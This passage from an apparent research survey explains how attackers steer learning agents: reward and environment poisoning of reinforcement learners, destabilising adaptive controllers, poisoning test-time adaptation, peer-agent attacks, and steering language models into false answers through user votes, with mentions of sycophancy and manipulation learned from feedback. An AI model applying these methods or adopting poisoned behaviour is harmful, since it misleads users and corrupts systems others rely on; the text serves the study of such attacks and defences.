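Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ widely in value. This helps only if the gaps grow relative to Δ. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't help if the attacker can also make changes ten times as large. The proof also requires the agent's learning rate to shrink towards zero. Agents that have to follow a changing world usually keep their learning rate up, so their estimates keep fluctuating when outcomes are random, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

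### Attackers who watch the agent learn

An attack is non-adaptive if each false reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state, as with the fixed reward changes that Rakhsha and colleagues compute. In an adaptive attack, the false reward also depends on the agent's current Q-table. "Adaptive" here describes the attacker, since the agent keeps learning in both cases. The two kinds of attack differ greatly in speed, which Zhang and colleagues measure by counting the steps on which the agent's Q-table does not yet favour the target actions. This count measures time rather than the total change the attacker makes.

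A non-adaptive attack can be slow because the agent has to visit a state before it can learn the wrong action there. In the row of squares, the agent starts next to the goal and prefers to move right. It picks a random action one time in ten, so it moves left with a probability of 0.05. Each additional square multiplies the expected time for the agent to reach the leftmost square by about 19. The bound the paper proves on the time a non-adaptive attack takes grows exponentially with the number of states.

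An adaptive attacker can lead the agent to the squares where it needs to be taught. After each action, the attacker calculates what the Q-value would become and chooses a false reward that raises the value of a wanted action just above those of the other actions, or lowers the value of an unwanted action just below them. The attacker first uses this to teach a temporary policy of moving left, then teaches the target action in the left-most square, and then works back towards the start. This order matters because an agent taught first to move right in the second square would rarely reach the left-most square.

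On grid-like problems, the number of steps this attack needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, provided that the target policy specifies actions in few of them (roughly the logarithm of the total). With two actions and 10% exploration, each additional target state multiplies part of the bound on the number of steps by 20. This restriction does little to ensure safety, because an unsafe policy may need only one or two wrong actions in critical states.

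In 1,000 trial runs of 100,000 steps on the five squares, the non-adaptive attack with a cap of 0.2 left the agent off target for about 9,430 steps on average. The adaptive attack with a cap of 1 left it off target for about 30. But a change of 1 is ten times the normal reward for a move, so a simple range check might catch it. At a cap of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones.

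### The agent as part of the attacker's decision problem

The best false reward depends on what the agent has learned so far, so Zhang and colleagues treat the attack as a reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker's state consists of the agent's state, action and next state, the true reward, and the agent's entire Q-table. The attacker's action is a change to the reward between −Δ and Δ. The agent then updates its Q-table and picks its next action, and the real environment responds, which produces the attacker's next state. The agent's learning rule is therefore part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's penalty at each step is how far the Q-values of the target actions fall short of exceeding those of the other actions by a set margin.

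An attacker can solve this problem with ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Used alone, the algorithm the researchers chose did not secure all the target actions in any of four experiments. They attribute this to its failure to find rare target states. It did much better when it started from the hand-designed adaptive attack. This combination cut the time from 30 steps to 13 on the five squares, and from about 1,000 steps to about 500 for one target policy on a 10 × 10 grid.

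The same formulation applies to agents that use neural networks, but the attacker's state must include the network's weights and any stored experience that the agent trains on. Few outsiders can see these, so the speed of adaptive attacks is mainly a concern where an attacker has inside access or can run an accurate copy of the agent.

### A test for agents that generalise

Zhang and colleagues' main results concern agents that keep a separate estimate for every action in every state. Larger agents have to generalise, as Lyft's system does when one trip changes the estimates for neighbouring places. This can hinder an attacker, because a false reward for one action may also change the estimate for another.

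Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues analyse this for linear Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process formally describes an environment by its states, actions, rewards and transitions. In the linear kind, a list of d features, φ(s, a), describes each action a in each state s. The reward at step h of an episode is a weighted sum of these features, φ(s, a) · θₕ, where θₕ is the list of weights. Transition probabilities and Q-values are also linear in the features.

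They call such an environment attackable for a target policy π† if, for any no-regret learner, some attack makes it follow π† in all but a vanishing share of T episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. To test this, one looks for false weights θ†ₕ that make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

- Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε
- φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ
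- ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d

The two conditions on actions apply at every step and in every state that the target policy visits. The inequality requires the target action's Q-value to exceed that of every other action a by at least ε under the false rewards. The equation keeps the target action's reward at its true value, so the attacker changes no rewards when the agent acts as intended. The limit on the length of θ†ₕ keeps the false rewards bounded. With the target policy and the transitions fixed, Q† is linear in the false weights, so the problem is convex and standard software can find the largest margin, ε*. The environment is attackable if ε* is above zero and intrinsically robust if it is zero or below.

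Suppose again that the robot has two routes, and that it describes each by one feature, the share of parcels that arrive intact, which is 1.0 on the safe route and 0.6 on the unsafe one. The true weight is 1, so the rewards are 1.0 and 0.6 as before. If the attacker reports a reward of 0.5 for the safe route, the robot infers a weight of 0.5 and predicts only 0.3 for the unsafe route, which is the target action, so the safe route still looks better. The equation requires the false weight to reproduce the unsafe route's true reward of 0.6, so the weight must be 1 and ε* is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. To reverse the robot's preference, the attacker would have to push the weight below zero by turning the unsafe route's reward of 0.6 negative on every trip, and over a million trips those changes would total about 600,000.

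Now suppose the robot has a second feature that is present only on the safe route. The features are (0.8, 0.6) for the safe route and (0.6, 0) for the unsafe one, with true weights of 1 and 1/3, so the true rewards are still 1.0 and 0.6. The attacker can now lower the second weight to −1 without affecting the unsafe route. The safe route's reward then appears to be 0.2, and ε* is +0.4. The second feature lets the robot distinguish the routes more precisely, but it also lets the attacker change the safe route's apparent reward separately. A table with a separate entry for every action is the extreme case, since the attacker can change the reward for one action without affecting the reward estimate for any other.

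### Why the sign of ε* decides the cost

If ε* is positive, the attacker falsifies rewards only when the agent departs from the target policy. The total amount of falsification then grows more slowly than T, by the regret argument in the previous section.

For a negative ε*, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues argue by contradiction, using an ordinary learner called LSVI-UCB. This learner estimates the weights behind the Q-values by regression on past experience, adds a bonus to actions it has little data on, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose an attacker could steer it at a cost that grows more slowly than T. The agent would then follow the target policy almost all the time, and almost all its data on target actions would be genuine, so its estimates for those actions would approach the true values. Since it keeps choosing them, its estimates for the alternatives could not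 be higher. One could then derive from its estimates a set of false weights that meets every condition with a margin of at least zero, but a negative ε* means that no such weights exist. The cost of any successful attack must therefore grow in proportion to time. If ε* is exactly zero, the attacker can at best produce a tie, which gives the agent no reason to prefer the target action.

The proof of robustness covers only this learner, with a regression setting that the researchers changed from the original version. They show that the changed version is still a no-regret learner. Other no-regret learners may be easier to steer in the same environment. A robot that ignored the shared feature and kept a separate estimate for each route would be as easy to steer as the one in the earlier example. So an operator can't rely on a favourable ε* without also checking how the deployed agent generalises.

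### Attackers who don't know the environment

The test requires knowing the true rewards and transitions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe a two-stage attack for an attacker who knows only the features and the target policy. In the first stage, the attacker makes the target policy look best by changing the rewards of target actions as well as other actions. This takes more reward manipulation but is brief. The agent then starts following the target policy, and the attacker records the true rewards before replacing them. In the second stage, the attacker uses these records to calculate a penalty for every other action and makes small corrections for the earlier changes to target actions. If the first stage lasts about √T episodes, the total change to the rewards is of order T^(3/4).

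This still grows more slowly than T, but the average cost per episode falls slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. The result also depends on many conditions:

- The learner must be of a particular optimistic type that builds a model of its environment.
- The agent must stay within a set of states that the attacker has checked, and its experience must cover the features well.
- Both stages must find a large enough margin.
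- The learner's regret must stay within an assumed limit when the attack switches stages.

The formula's hidden multiplier is d^(3/2) H^(5/2) S, where d is the number of features, H the number of steps in an episode and S the number of states. For 10 features, 10 steps and 20 states, it is 200,000. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an attack on such a problem can change them by at most 10 in total per episode, and the formula gives a tighter limit than that only after more than 10¹⁷ episodes. The attack's failure to find a margin doesn't prove that the environment is robust, since another attack might succeed.

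The attack in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* is much simpler. It subtracts Δ × d(a, π†(s)) from each reward, where d is the distance between the agent's action a and the target action π†(s), scaled between 0 and 1. If the actions are discrete, every action other than the target gets the full penalty Δ. The attacker only needs to store the target policy and see each state and action.

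Xu and Singh assume that, except with probability p, the agent learns well enough that its actions are on average within δ of the best ones. The total change over T steps is then at most (δ + p)TΔ. For example, if δ + p is 0.05, Δ is 2 and T is a million, the limit is 100,000. This limit grows in proportion to T unless the agent keeps improving, so it is weaker than the guarantee for no-regret learners. It also holds only if the penalty is large enough to make the target policy best, which an attacker who doesn't know the environment can't check in advance. They report that the attack steered several modern deep-learning agents with small budgets on tasks including MountainCar and HalfCheetah.

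### Tests on learned features

Few realistic tasks come with features that make them linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a neural network to find suitable features for three simulated control tasks. In Half-Cheetah, the target policy makes a two-legged robot run backwards instead of forwards. In MountainCar, it drives the car up the wrong hill. In Pendulum, it holds the pendulum sideways instead of upright.

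Training the network involves chance, so repeated runs on the same task produced different features, some with a positive ε* and some without. The "vulnerable" and "robust" environments in this experiment are therefore different learned descriptions of the same task. For every task, the researchers collected 100 environments of each type and attacked an agent in each environment for up to 20,000 episodes, with full knowledge of the learned features. They checked whether the total cost grew more slowly after an early period and whether the agent ended up showing the target behaviour.

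| Task | Predicted vulnerable: cost growth slowed | Predicted vulnerable: target behaviour appeared | Predicted robust: cost growth did not slow | Predicted robust: target behaviour did not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

By these measures, attacks succeeded in 97 to 100% of the environments predicted to be vulnerable and failed in 88 to 95% of those predicted to be robust. The errors in the robust group matter most for safety. The agent adopted the target behaviour in 7 to 12% of those environments. This is consistent with the theory, which rules out only attacks that need little interference, but it means that the behaviour can still appear in an environment predicted to be robust.

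The researchers also stopped the feature training early to get enough variety, which may have skewed the results. If the robust descriptions tended to come from less complete training, agents using them might have resisted the target policy partly because they learned everything less well.

The paper's graphs also show how close the agent came to the target policy, measured by the distance between the two neural networks' weights. This is a poor measure because networks with very different weights can behave identically. The percentages in the table don't depend on this measure.

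A further test measured how often errors in the inputs change the verdict. On small artificial problems with ε* within 0.1 of zero, the verdict stayed the same in 94% of cases under the weakest noise in the reward weights, but in only 60% under the strongest. On clear-cut problems, it stayed the same in at least 98% of cases at every noise level. Noise in the transitions never changed the verdict. Noise in the features often did, even at low levels, and in a realistic task the features have to be learned.

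### An attacker who will accept any unsafe policy

The convex test assumes that the attacker changes only rewards and wants one exact policy. It leaves out the further options of an attacker who can also alter transitions. An attacker who would accept any unsafe policy is harder to rule out, because a negative ε* for one target policy does not rule out the others. For example, if a specification forbids one action in one state, and each state has two actions, a system with nine states has 256 unsafe policies out of 512, and one with 100 states has about 6 × 10²⁹ unsafe policies.

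Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the test to a set of acceptable actions in each state, but only for policies that visit the same states. If the policies visit different states, the false rewards for one policy may lead the agent into states where the attack no longer works, so each policy needs its own test. Unsafe policies often visit different states from safe ones, so the extension covers only part of the problem.

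The test also checks whether the agent almost always follows the target, but an attacker who wants a single collision may need the forbidden action only once and could then stop interfering. An attack can also be practical even if the total manipulation it requires grows in proportion to time. At 0.001 per episode, the total is only 1,000 over a million episodes.

For this attacker, the older threshold on single changes is more useful. Zhang and colleagues' limit on Q-values implies that a forbidden action can't overtake the best action if Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times the gap between them. If the best action is safe in every state, an operator can rule out every unsafe policy at once by applying this threshold to the smallest gap between a forbidden action and the best one. Small gaps between safe actions don't matter. The protection is narrow, however. With a γ of 0.99 and forbidden actions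 that are worse by at least 10, it holds only while each false reward is within 0.05 of the true one. It also depends on the shrinking learning rate, and an agent that explores at random may still try a forbidden action.

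## Steering through inputs, physical surroundings and other agents

Few outsiders can falsify the rewards or transitions that an agent receives, as the attackers in the previous two sections could. Many more can send a system a signal, change its surroundings, or deal with it as a customer or competitor. These routes give an attacker less control, because the attacker can only produce effects that the real system allows. The evidence for them comes from mathematical proofs, simulations, and tests that engineers ran on a small drone to check its controller, not to attack it.

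### Signals that destabilise an adaptive controller

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs a machine, so it is an adapting agent even though it usually receives no reward. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that an ordinary repeating signal could lead the leading designs of the time to adjust their settings until they became unstable.

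In these designs, a reference model calculates how the machine should respond to a command. The controller subtracts the model's output from the machine's measured output to get an error, e. It drives the machine with a weighted sum of signals, such as the command and the measured output, and keeps adjusting each weight k:

dk/dt = −g e w

Here w is the signal that k multiplies, and g sets the speed of adjustment. If the output is too high while w is positive, the controller lowers the weight on w. Once the machine behaves like the model, the error is zero and the weights stop changing.

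If the error never disappears, the weights may never stop changing. Suppose w contains a wave of amplitude c, and the error contains a wave of the same frequency with amplitude a. Their product averages ½ac cos φ, where φ is the phase difference between the waves, which is usually not zero. As an illustration, if a = 0.2, c = 1, g = 1 and the waves are in step, the weight shifts by an average of 0.1 per second, or 6 per minute, although this part of the error never exceeds 0.2.

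Errors persist for two reasons. Every machine has some fast behaviour that the designer's model leaves out, so at high frequencies the machine can't match the reference model whatever the weights are. Outside disturbances, such as electrical hum, also reach the measured output, and the controller responds to them as if its own settings were wrong.

Rohrs and colleagues simulated a machine with a simple main response and two faster, heavily damped modes that the controller's design ignored. These are their main results, with t in seconds:

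| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8.0t | None | Settled |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | A weight drifted until the system became unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 | Output settled for a long time, then became unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), the controlled machine responds half a cycle late, so corrections add to the error. The error and the weights both grow until the loop amplifies its own signal, and the system then fails quickly. At 8 radians per second, the delay is shorter, and the controller coped with a slightly larger command.

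An operator can keep dangerous frequencies out of the commands, but has much less control over disturbances, which caused drift at every frequency Rohrs and colleagues tried, including a constant offset. The output could look steady while a weight drifted towards the point of failure, so someone monitoring only the output would have had little warning.

The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. If an attacker halves the disturbance, the system takes four times as long to fail, and the total disturbance over that time doubles. However, the analysis gives no level below which a lasting signal is harmless. On a second simulated machine, whose hidden modes were less damped, a disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t was enough to cause failure.

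This is a crude method of attack because the attacker can make the system fail but can't choose the policy it learns before it fails. The result also applies to controllers without later safeguards, such as limits on the weights or a term that pulls them back towards zero. The findings caused so much debate among control engineers that when Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published a journal version under the same title, the editor added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

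In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010) recreated the problem with a small drone. They added an adaptive controller to a commercial autopilot to improve its turning, and inserted an artificial lag that the controller's design did not account for. They first ran the system with the flight hardware connected to a simulation. A conventional adaptive controller followed slow turning commands well. But when the command swung back and forth about once every six seconds, the controller suddenly began commanding turn rates of up to 100 degrees per second in either direction, and continued for about 20 seconds. The autopilot's built-in limits restrained these commands. The engineers judged that without those limits, a real drone would probably have been lost.

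The engineers also flew the drone with a newer type of controller, which remained stable. These tests are closer to field conditions than anything else in this section, but the engineers inserted the hidden lag themselves and fully controlled the commands. An attacker would need to influence the commands or the sensors and find an existing weakness.

### Inputs that change how a model reads other inputs

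Many agents rely on a perception model to interpret camera images or other sensor data. Some perception models adjust to the data they receive after deployment, a technique called test-time adaptation. This helps when conditions change, for example when fog makes every image paler. The new data have no labels to measure errors against, so the model has to adjust to general properties of the inputs. A common method rescales each internal feature using its average and spread across the current batch, so every input in the batch affects how the model interprets the others.

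Suppose a model examines ten images at a time and reports a pedestrian if a certain feature is more than one standard deviation above the batch average. In one batch, the feature is 6 in an image of a pedestrian and 2 in nine images of an empty road. The average is 2.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so the pedestrian scores 3.0 and the model reports it. Now an attacker replaces one empty image with an image in which the feature is 22. The average rises to 4.4 and the standard deviation to about 6.0. The pedestrian's score falls to 0.27, and the model misses it, although nobody has touched that image. (The numbers are invented.)

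Wu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this kind of attack on image classifiers in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. They added a small share of malicious images to a batch, which caused models using several adaptation methods to misclassify other, unaltered images. The attack would not work on a frozen model that processes each image separately.

How long the damage lasts depends on what the model keeps between batches. If it recalculates the average and spread for each batch, the errors end with the batch, and the attack is closer to evasion. Some methods also update the model's weights to make its current predictions more confident. If the model keeps these updates, the damage affects later batches too, and the attack is poisoning. The experiments cover classifiers, so they don't show whether an agent that acts on the wrong classifications would learn an unsafe policy.

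### Changing the surroundings

An attacker who can't falsify an agent's records may still be able to change its surroundings. Friction, wind, slopes and obstacles all affect where an action leads. In *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) steered agents this way without altering any reward. Their agent crosses a grid representing rough ground and loses one point per step, so it looks for the quickest path. Whether it succeeds in moving to a neighbouring cell depends on the difference in height between the two cells. The attacker can raise or lower cells to try to make the agent take a different path to the same destination.

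The attack alternates with the agent's learning. The agent learns for a fixed number of steps, the attacker examines its current policy and adjusts the heights, and the agent then learns on the new ground. To decide on the adjustments, the attacker compares two descriptions of what happens next. In both, the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ and then to action a′ is

P(s′, a′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a) × π(a′ | s′)

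where T describes the ground and π is the policy. The actual version, P, uses the altered ground and the agent's current policy. The ideal version, P*, uses the original ground and the target policy. The attacker's penalty is the average of log(P/P*) over what the agent actually does. The penalty is zero only if the agent follows the target policy on ground that behaves as it originally did, so it discourages both failure and conspicuous changes. The attacker learns a strategy for reducing it with deep reinforcement learning.

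By the end of training, the agent took the desired action in 95% of the target states. For comparison, Xu and colleagues ran two versions of Zhang and colleagues' adaptive reward-poisoning attack, which reached 85% and 40%. These results don't show which approach requires less interference, because changes in height and reward have no common unit.

The changes were not always small either. In a second grid, which had two goals, the attacker wanted the agent to finish at the one it would normally pass up. One change raised the agent's chance of staying in a cell by 0.793 when it took a particular action there. An alert operator who saw the agent try to move and usually fail would have good reason to inspect the site.

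Attacks trained against one learning algorithm also worked against others. Xu and colleagues trained attackers on stand-in agents, each using one of three algorithms, then tested each attacker on agents that used the other algorithms. All the attacks reached a success rate above 80% within 3,000 steps. Xu and colleagues explain that the best policy depends on the environment, and the algorithm affects only how efficiently the agent finds it. In another test, the attacker had to infer the agent's policy from the agent's movements. This attack was slower but just as successful in the end.

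In these experiments the attacker still knew exactly how height affected movement. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, removed that assumption. Their attacker watches the agent's path and uses a neural network to compress it into a short list of numbers, z. The network learns to do this by predicting the agent's next action and next state from z, so z has to capture both the policy and the way the environment responds. The attacker's penalty is

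(1 − ω) × (1 − similarity of z to z*) + ω × (size of the change to the environment)

where z* represents the desired path and ω sets the importance of keeping changes small. On the rough-ground task, with ω at zero, the attack altered 54% of the environment's settings by the paper's measure. With ω at 0.5 the figure fell to 40%, but the attacker took much longer to learn a successful strategy.

Xu and colleagues also tested the attack on LunarLander, a simulation where an agent learns to land a spacecraft between two flags. The attacker could change the wind's strength and direction once every 80 training episodes, and wanted the craft to hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 time steps instead of landing. Agents using DQN, the type of network that Behzadan and Munir attacked, adopted the target behaviour within two rounds of changes. Agents using PPO, a widely used policy-gradient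 method, took three rounds, and agents using a simpler policy-gradient method took ten. Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to how often each algorithm updates its policy, which fits the earlier finding that efficient learners can be easier to steer.

Xu and colleagues report that the agents kept hovering when tested in the original conditions, without the attacker's wind. The attack had therefore changed what the agents learned, which Behzadan and Munir's experiment could not establish. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the agents would start landing again if they kept learning in normal wind.

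The attacker in this experiment was only partly ignorant, because it had first practised on a stand-in agent in the same simulated environment, resetting the agent and the environment repeatedly. On the rough-ground task, this took about 23 hours on a powerful graphics processor. A real attacker would need a good simulator or an identical system to practise on, and enough control over the surroundings. The measure of success is also generous, because it uses the attacker's own network to determine whether two paths are similar.

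The main difficulty for an operator is that every reward and transition in the agent's log really happened. A search for falsified data would find nothing, so the operator would have to compare the surroundings with an earlier record of them.

### Teaching a policy through another agent's behaviour

When two agents share an environment, each is part of the other's surroundings. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls only a peer, another agent that the victim interacts with while it learns. The attacker can't change the environment's rules or the victim's rewards. The victim learns a new policy in response to the peer, whereas an opponent that only exploits weaknesses in a frozen policy is a case of evasion.

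The smallest example has one state. The peer chooses a or b, and the victim can choose a, choose b or do nothing. The victim earns 1 if it matches the peer, 0 if it chooses the wrong letter, and r (between 0 and 1) if it does nothing. Without an attack, the peer always plays a, so the victim learns to play a, but the attacker wants the victim to do nothing.

If the peer plays a with probability p, the victim earns p on average by playing a and 1 − p by playing b, and one of these is always at least 0.5. Doing nothing can therefore be the best choice by a margin ε only if its reward r is at least 0.5 + ε and the peer chooses at random. Suppose r is 0.8 and ε is 0.05. Both p and 1 − p must then be at most 0.75, and the smallest change to the peer's behaviour is to play b a quarter of the time. If r is 0.6, the peer has to play b at least 45% of the time. If r is 0.5, no behaviour by the peer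 produces the required margin, but an attacker who could edit rewards could raise r above 1.

The example also shows that an attacker may have to keep up this kind of attack even after it has worked. An attacker who edits rewards can wait until the victim departs from the target policy, but the peer has to act before it knows what the victim will do. With r at 0.8, it therefore keeps playing b a quarter of the time even after the victim has learned to do nothing. If it went back to always playing a, a victim that still explored would discover that playing a earns a reward of 1 and return to it.

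In general, the victim experiences an average over the peer's actions:

R̂(s, a₂) = Σ π₁(a₁ | s) R(s, a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the peer's action, a₂ the victim's, and π₁ the peer's policy. The victim's transition probabilities are averages of the same kind. The attacker can choose only the weights π₁, which affect every action available to the victim, so making one action look bad also affects the others.

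Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether any peer policy can enforce a given target policy is NP-hard. As in the single-agent problem, the target only needs to be compared with its neighbours, at least when the victim keeps visiting every state. The problem is hard because the peer changes both the victim's reward in a state and how often the victim reaches that state, and these two effects multiply in each comparison. If the peer can't affect transitions, the second effect disappears and the problem becomes easy to solve.

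Computational hardness gives only weak protection, because an attacker needs to solve only one case. Mohammadi and colleagues propose a search that calculates how often the victim visits each state, then makes a small improvement to the peer's policy while treating those frequencies as fixed. The search repeats these two steps. A version that made large changes at each step performed worse, because the frequencies soon became inaccurate.

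They tested the search in two simulations. In a two-agent version of Rakhsha and colleagues' nine-state navigation task, the peer always goes left by default, and the victim benefits from matching it. The attacker wants the victim to go right in every state. In the other, the victim manages a warehouse and the peer creates the demand, by default ordering 0 to 9 items with equal probability. The attacker wants the warehouse to restock to 7 items whenever it has fewer, and otherwise buy nothing.

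The search found successful attacks in both tasks, at a considerably lower cost than simple strategies such as always ordering 7 items. The cost rose when the attacker had to secure a larger margin or when the peer followed the attacker's policy only part of the time. Below a certain level of influence, the search found no attack. This limit matters in practice because the simulated attacker controls all the demand on the warehouse, whereas a real customer usually accounts for a small part of it.

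The researchers then replaced the table-based method with neural networks for tasks with continuous positions. The victim receives more reward the closer it gets to a goal, but the target policy is to stop at a certain distance from it. The attacker alternated between improving its own policy and training a simulated victim, giving the victim more training at each stage so that it could respond properly. New victims trained against the finished attacker generally came closer to the target policy than victims facing simpler attackers. These are small simulated tasks, and the theory assumes that the victim fully adjusts to one fixed peer policy, so neither shows how a victim would respond while the peer's behaviour is still changing.

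### Exploiting learners that have no regret

An attacker may care less about which policy the victim learns than about what the attacker gains from it. For instance, a seller may want a buyer's bidding agent to learn to overpay. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves results about how much a player can gain in a repeated game against an opponent that uses a no-regret learning algorithm.

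The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is the most that one player, the leader, can earn per round by publicly committing to a strategy before a rational opponent picks its best reply. The strategy may involve choosing actions at random with stated probabilities. Deng and colleagues prove that a leader can get as close as it likes to this value against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. Against some no-regret learners, the leader can earn more.

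The extra gain comes from what they call mean-based learners, which nearly always choose the action that would have earned the most in total so far. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions with better past results. The table below is adapted from their proof, with 0.1 in place of a quantity that shrinks as the game gets longer. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first and the learner's second.

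| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Against a rational opponent, the leader can't average more than 0. It scores above 0 only when it plays Bottom and the opponent plays Right. But if the leader plays Bottom more than half the time, Mid becomes the opponent's best reply and the leader loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its gains when the opponent plays Right are no larger than its losses.

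Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far. The leader plays Top for the first 500 rounds. The learner plays Left, and the leader earns nothing. At the halfway point, the totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Mid and 0 for Right.

The leader then switches to Bottom for the remaining 500 rounds. Left loses 1 per round, so after 50 rounds its total falls to 0 and the learner moves to Right. Mid is now the best reply in every round, but it needs the whole second half to make up its deficit of 500. The learner therefore plays Right for the last 450 rounds, and the leader earns 2 in each. The leader's total is 900, or 0.9 per round, compared with 0 against a rational opponent. In longer games with a smaller payoff in place of 0.1, the average approaches 1.

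The learner has zero regret, so by the usual measure it has done nothing wrong. Its total payoff is 0, the same as it would have earned by always playing Mid or always playing Right. Always playing Left would have earned −450.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. For each action, it takes all the rounds in which the learner chose that action and calculates how much more the learner would have earned by replacing it with the best single alternative throughout those rounds. In symbols,

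swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [ r(π(iₜ), t) − r(iₜ, t) ]

where iₜ is the action chosen in round t, r(i, t) is what action i would have earned in that round, and π here is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action. In the example, no replacement for Left would have done better over the rounds in which the learner played it. Replacing Right with Mid would have earned 1 in each of 450 rounds. The swap regret is 450, or 0.45 per round.

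A no-swap-regret learner's average swap regret per round tends to zero. Deng and colleagues prove that a leader facing such a learner can't beat the Stackelberg value in the long run. This value is the most a leader can earn when the opponent plays a best reply. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be close to the best reply to the leader's average behaviour, since otherwise the learner would have swap regret. The leader's earnings therefore can't exceed the Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount in any group, or in total.

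The same limit holds for any no-regret learner that has only two actions, because ordinary regret and swap regret then vanish together. It also holds in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The leader can therefore earn extra profit only if the learner has at least three actions and the game is not zero-sum.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that the condition is also necessary, because for any algorithm without low swap regret there is some game in which a leader can exceed the Stackelberg value by an amount that grows in proportion to time. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) adds that against a no-swap-regret learner, the leader does best in the long run by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round. A standard method converts no-regret algorithms into no-swap-regret ones, so a designer could adopt this protection.

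Low swap regret only limits how much a leader can gain by changing its behaviour over time, and doesn't make the learned policy safe. A no-swap-regret learner still adopts the best reply to whatever it faces, so a leader can choose behaviour that makes a particular reply the best. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example with r at 0.8, a peer that played b a quarter of the time would also teach a no-swap-regret victim to do nothing.

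The guarantee may also take a long time to become useful. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the leader's advantage over the Stackelberg value fades very slowly. The paper also notes that games with private information or sequential moves require stronger conditions. Most reinforcement-learning agents make sequences of decisions, so low swap regret alone may not protect them even from this kind of exploitation.

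## Steering language models through user feedback and stored memory

The attackers in the previous section needed some control over an agent's environment or a large share of its interactions. An attacker may need only an ordinary account to steer a chatbot that learns from its users. A chatbot can also adapt without changing its weights, by keeping notes between conversations, and outsiders can insert false entries into those notes. Researchers have tested both attacks on real language models, mostly in simulated deployments.

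### How votes become a training signal

Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to a language model usually treat a whole reply as one action. The state is the conversation so far, and the policy is the model's probability of producing each possible reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop for ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated replies more likely. A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down can be one of those signals.

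Providers value user votes because the votes cost nothing to collect and show what pleases customers, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that uses such preferences, needs only single replies, each with a vote for or against, the form in which providers receive most feedback. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), another such method, needs two replies to the same prompt and a record of which was better. Both methods compare the model with a fixed reference copy and discourage it from moving far from that copy.

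Each user supplies the model's observations and some of its rewards, and is therefore part of its local environment. But a chatbot serves everyone from the same weights, so votes from one account can change the replies that other people get. The same is true of Cursor Tab.

### Why an uncertain answer is easiest to move

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), from a group based at MIT, considers an attacker who chooses prompts and votes on the model's replies but can't write them. This seems to be a severe restriction, because the attacker can reward a false answer only if the model already gives it sometimes, and has nothing to change if the model always gives it.

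A simplified calculation shows what lies between. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p, and the attacker rewards it each time. In a basic policy-gradient update with learning rate α, one reward raises the answer's underlying score by α(1 − p), since a likely answer has less room to rise. The attacker gets to give that reward in a share p of attempts. The average rise per attempt is therefore

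α p (1 − p)

This is largest when p is 0.5. At that point one attempt moves the score about 25 times as far as it would at a p of 0.01 or 0.99. (KTO and DPO weight their examples differently, so the formula illustrates the principle and doesn't describe either method exactly.)

The attacker therefore words a request so that the model gives a true and a false answer about equally often, then votes for the false one. When Hillel and colleagues tested such requests, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the false answer in 47% of trials and Zephyr-7B-beta in 68%. Both models are freely available and have about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, though the researchers tested only its replies and did not retrain it.

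The votes reward an answer to a contrived request, but the attack matters only if the learned preference carries over when someone else later asks a plain question. This step is harder, and it worked better when the attacker's request also contained the plain question.

### What the retrained models said

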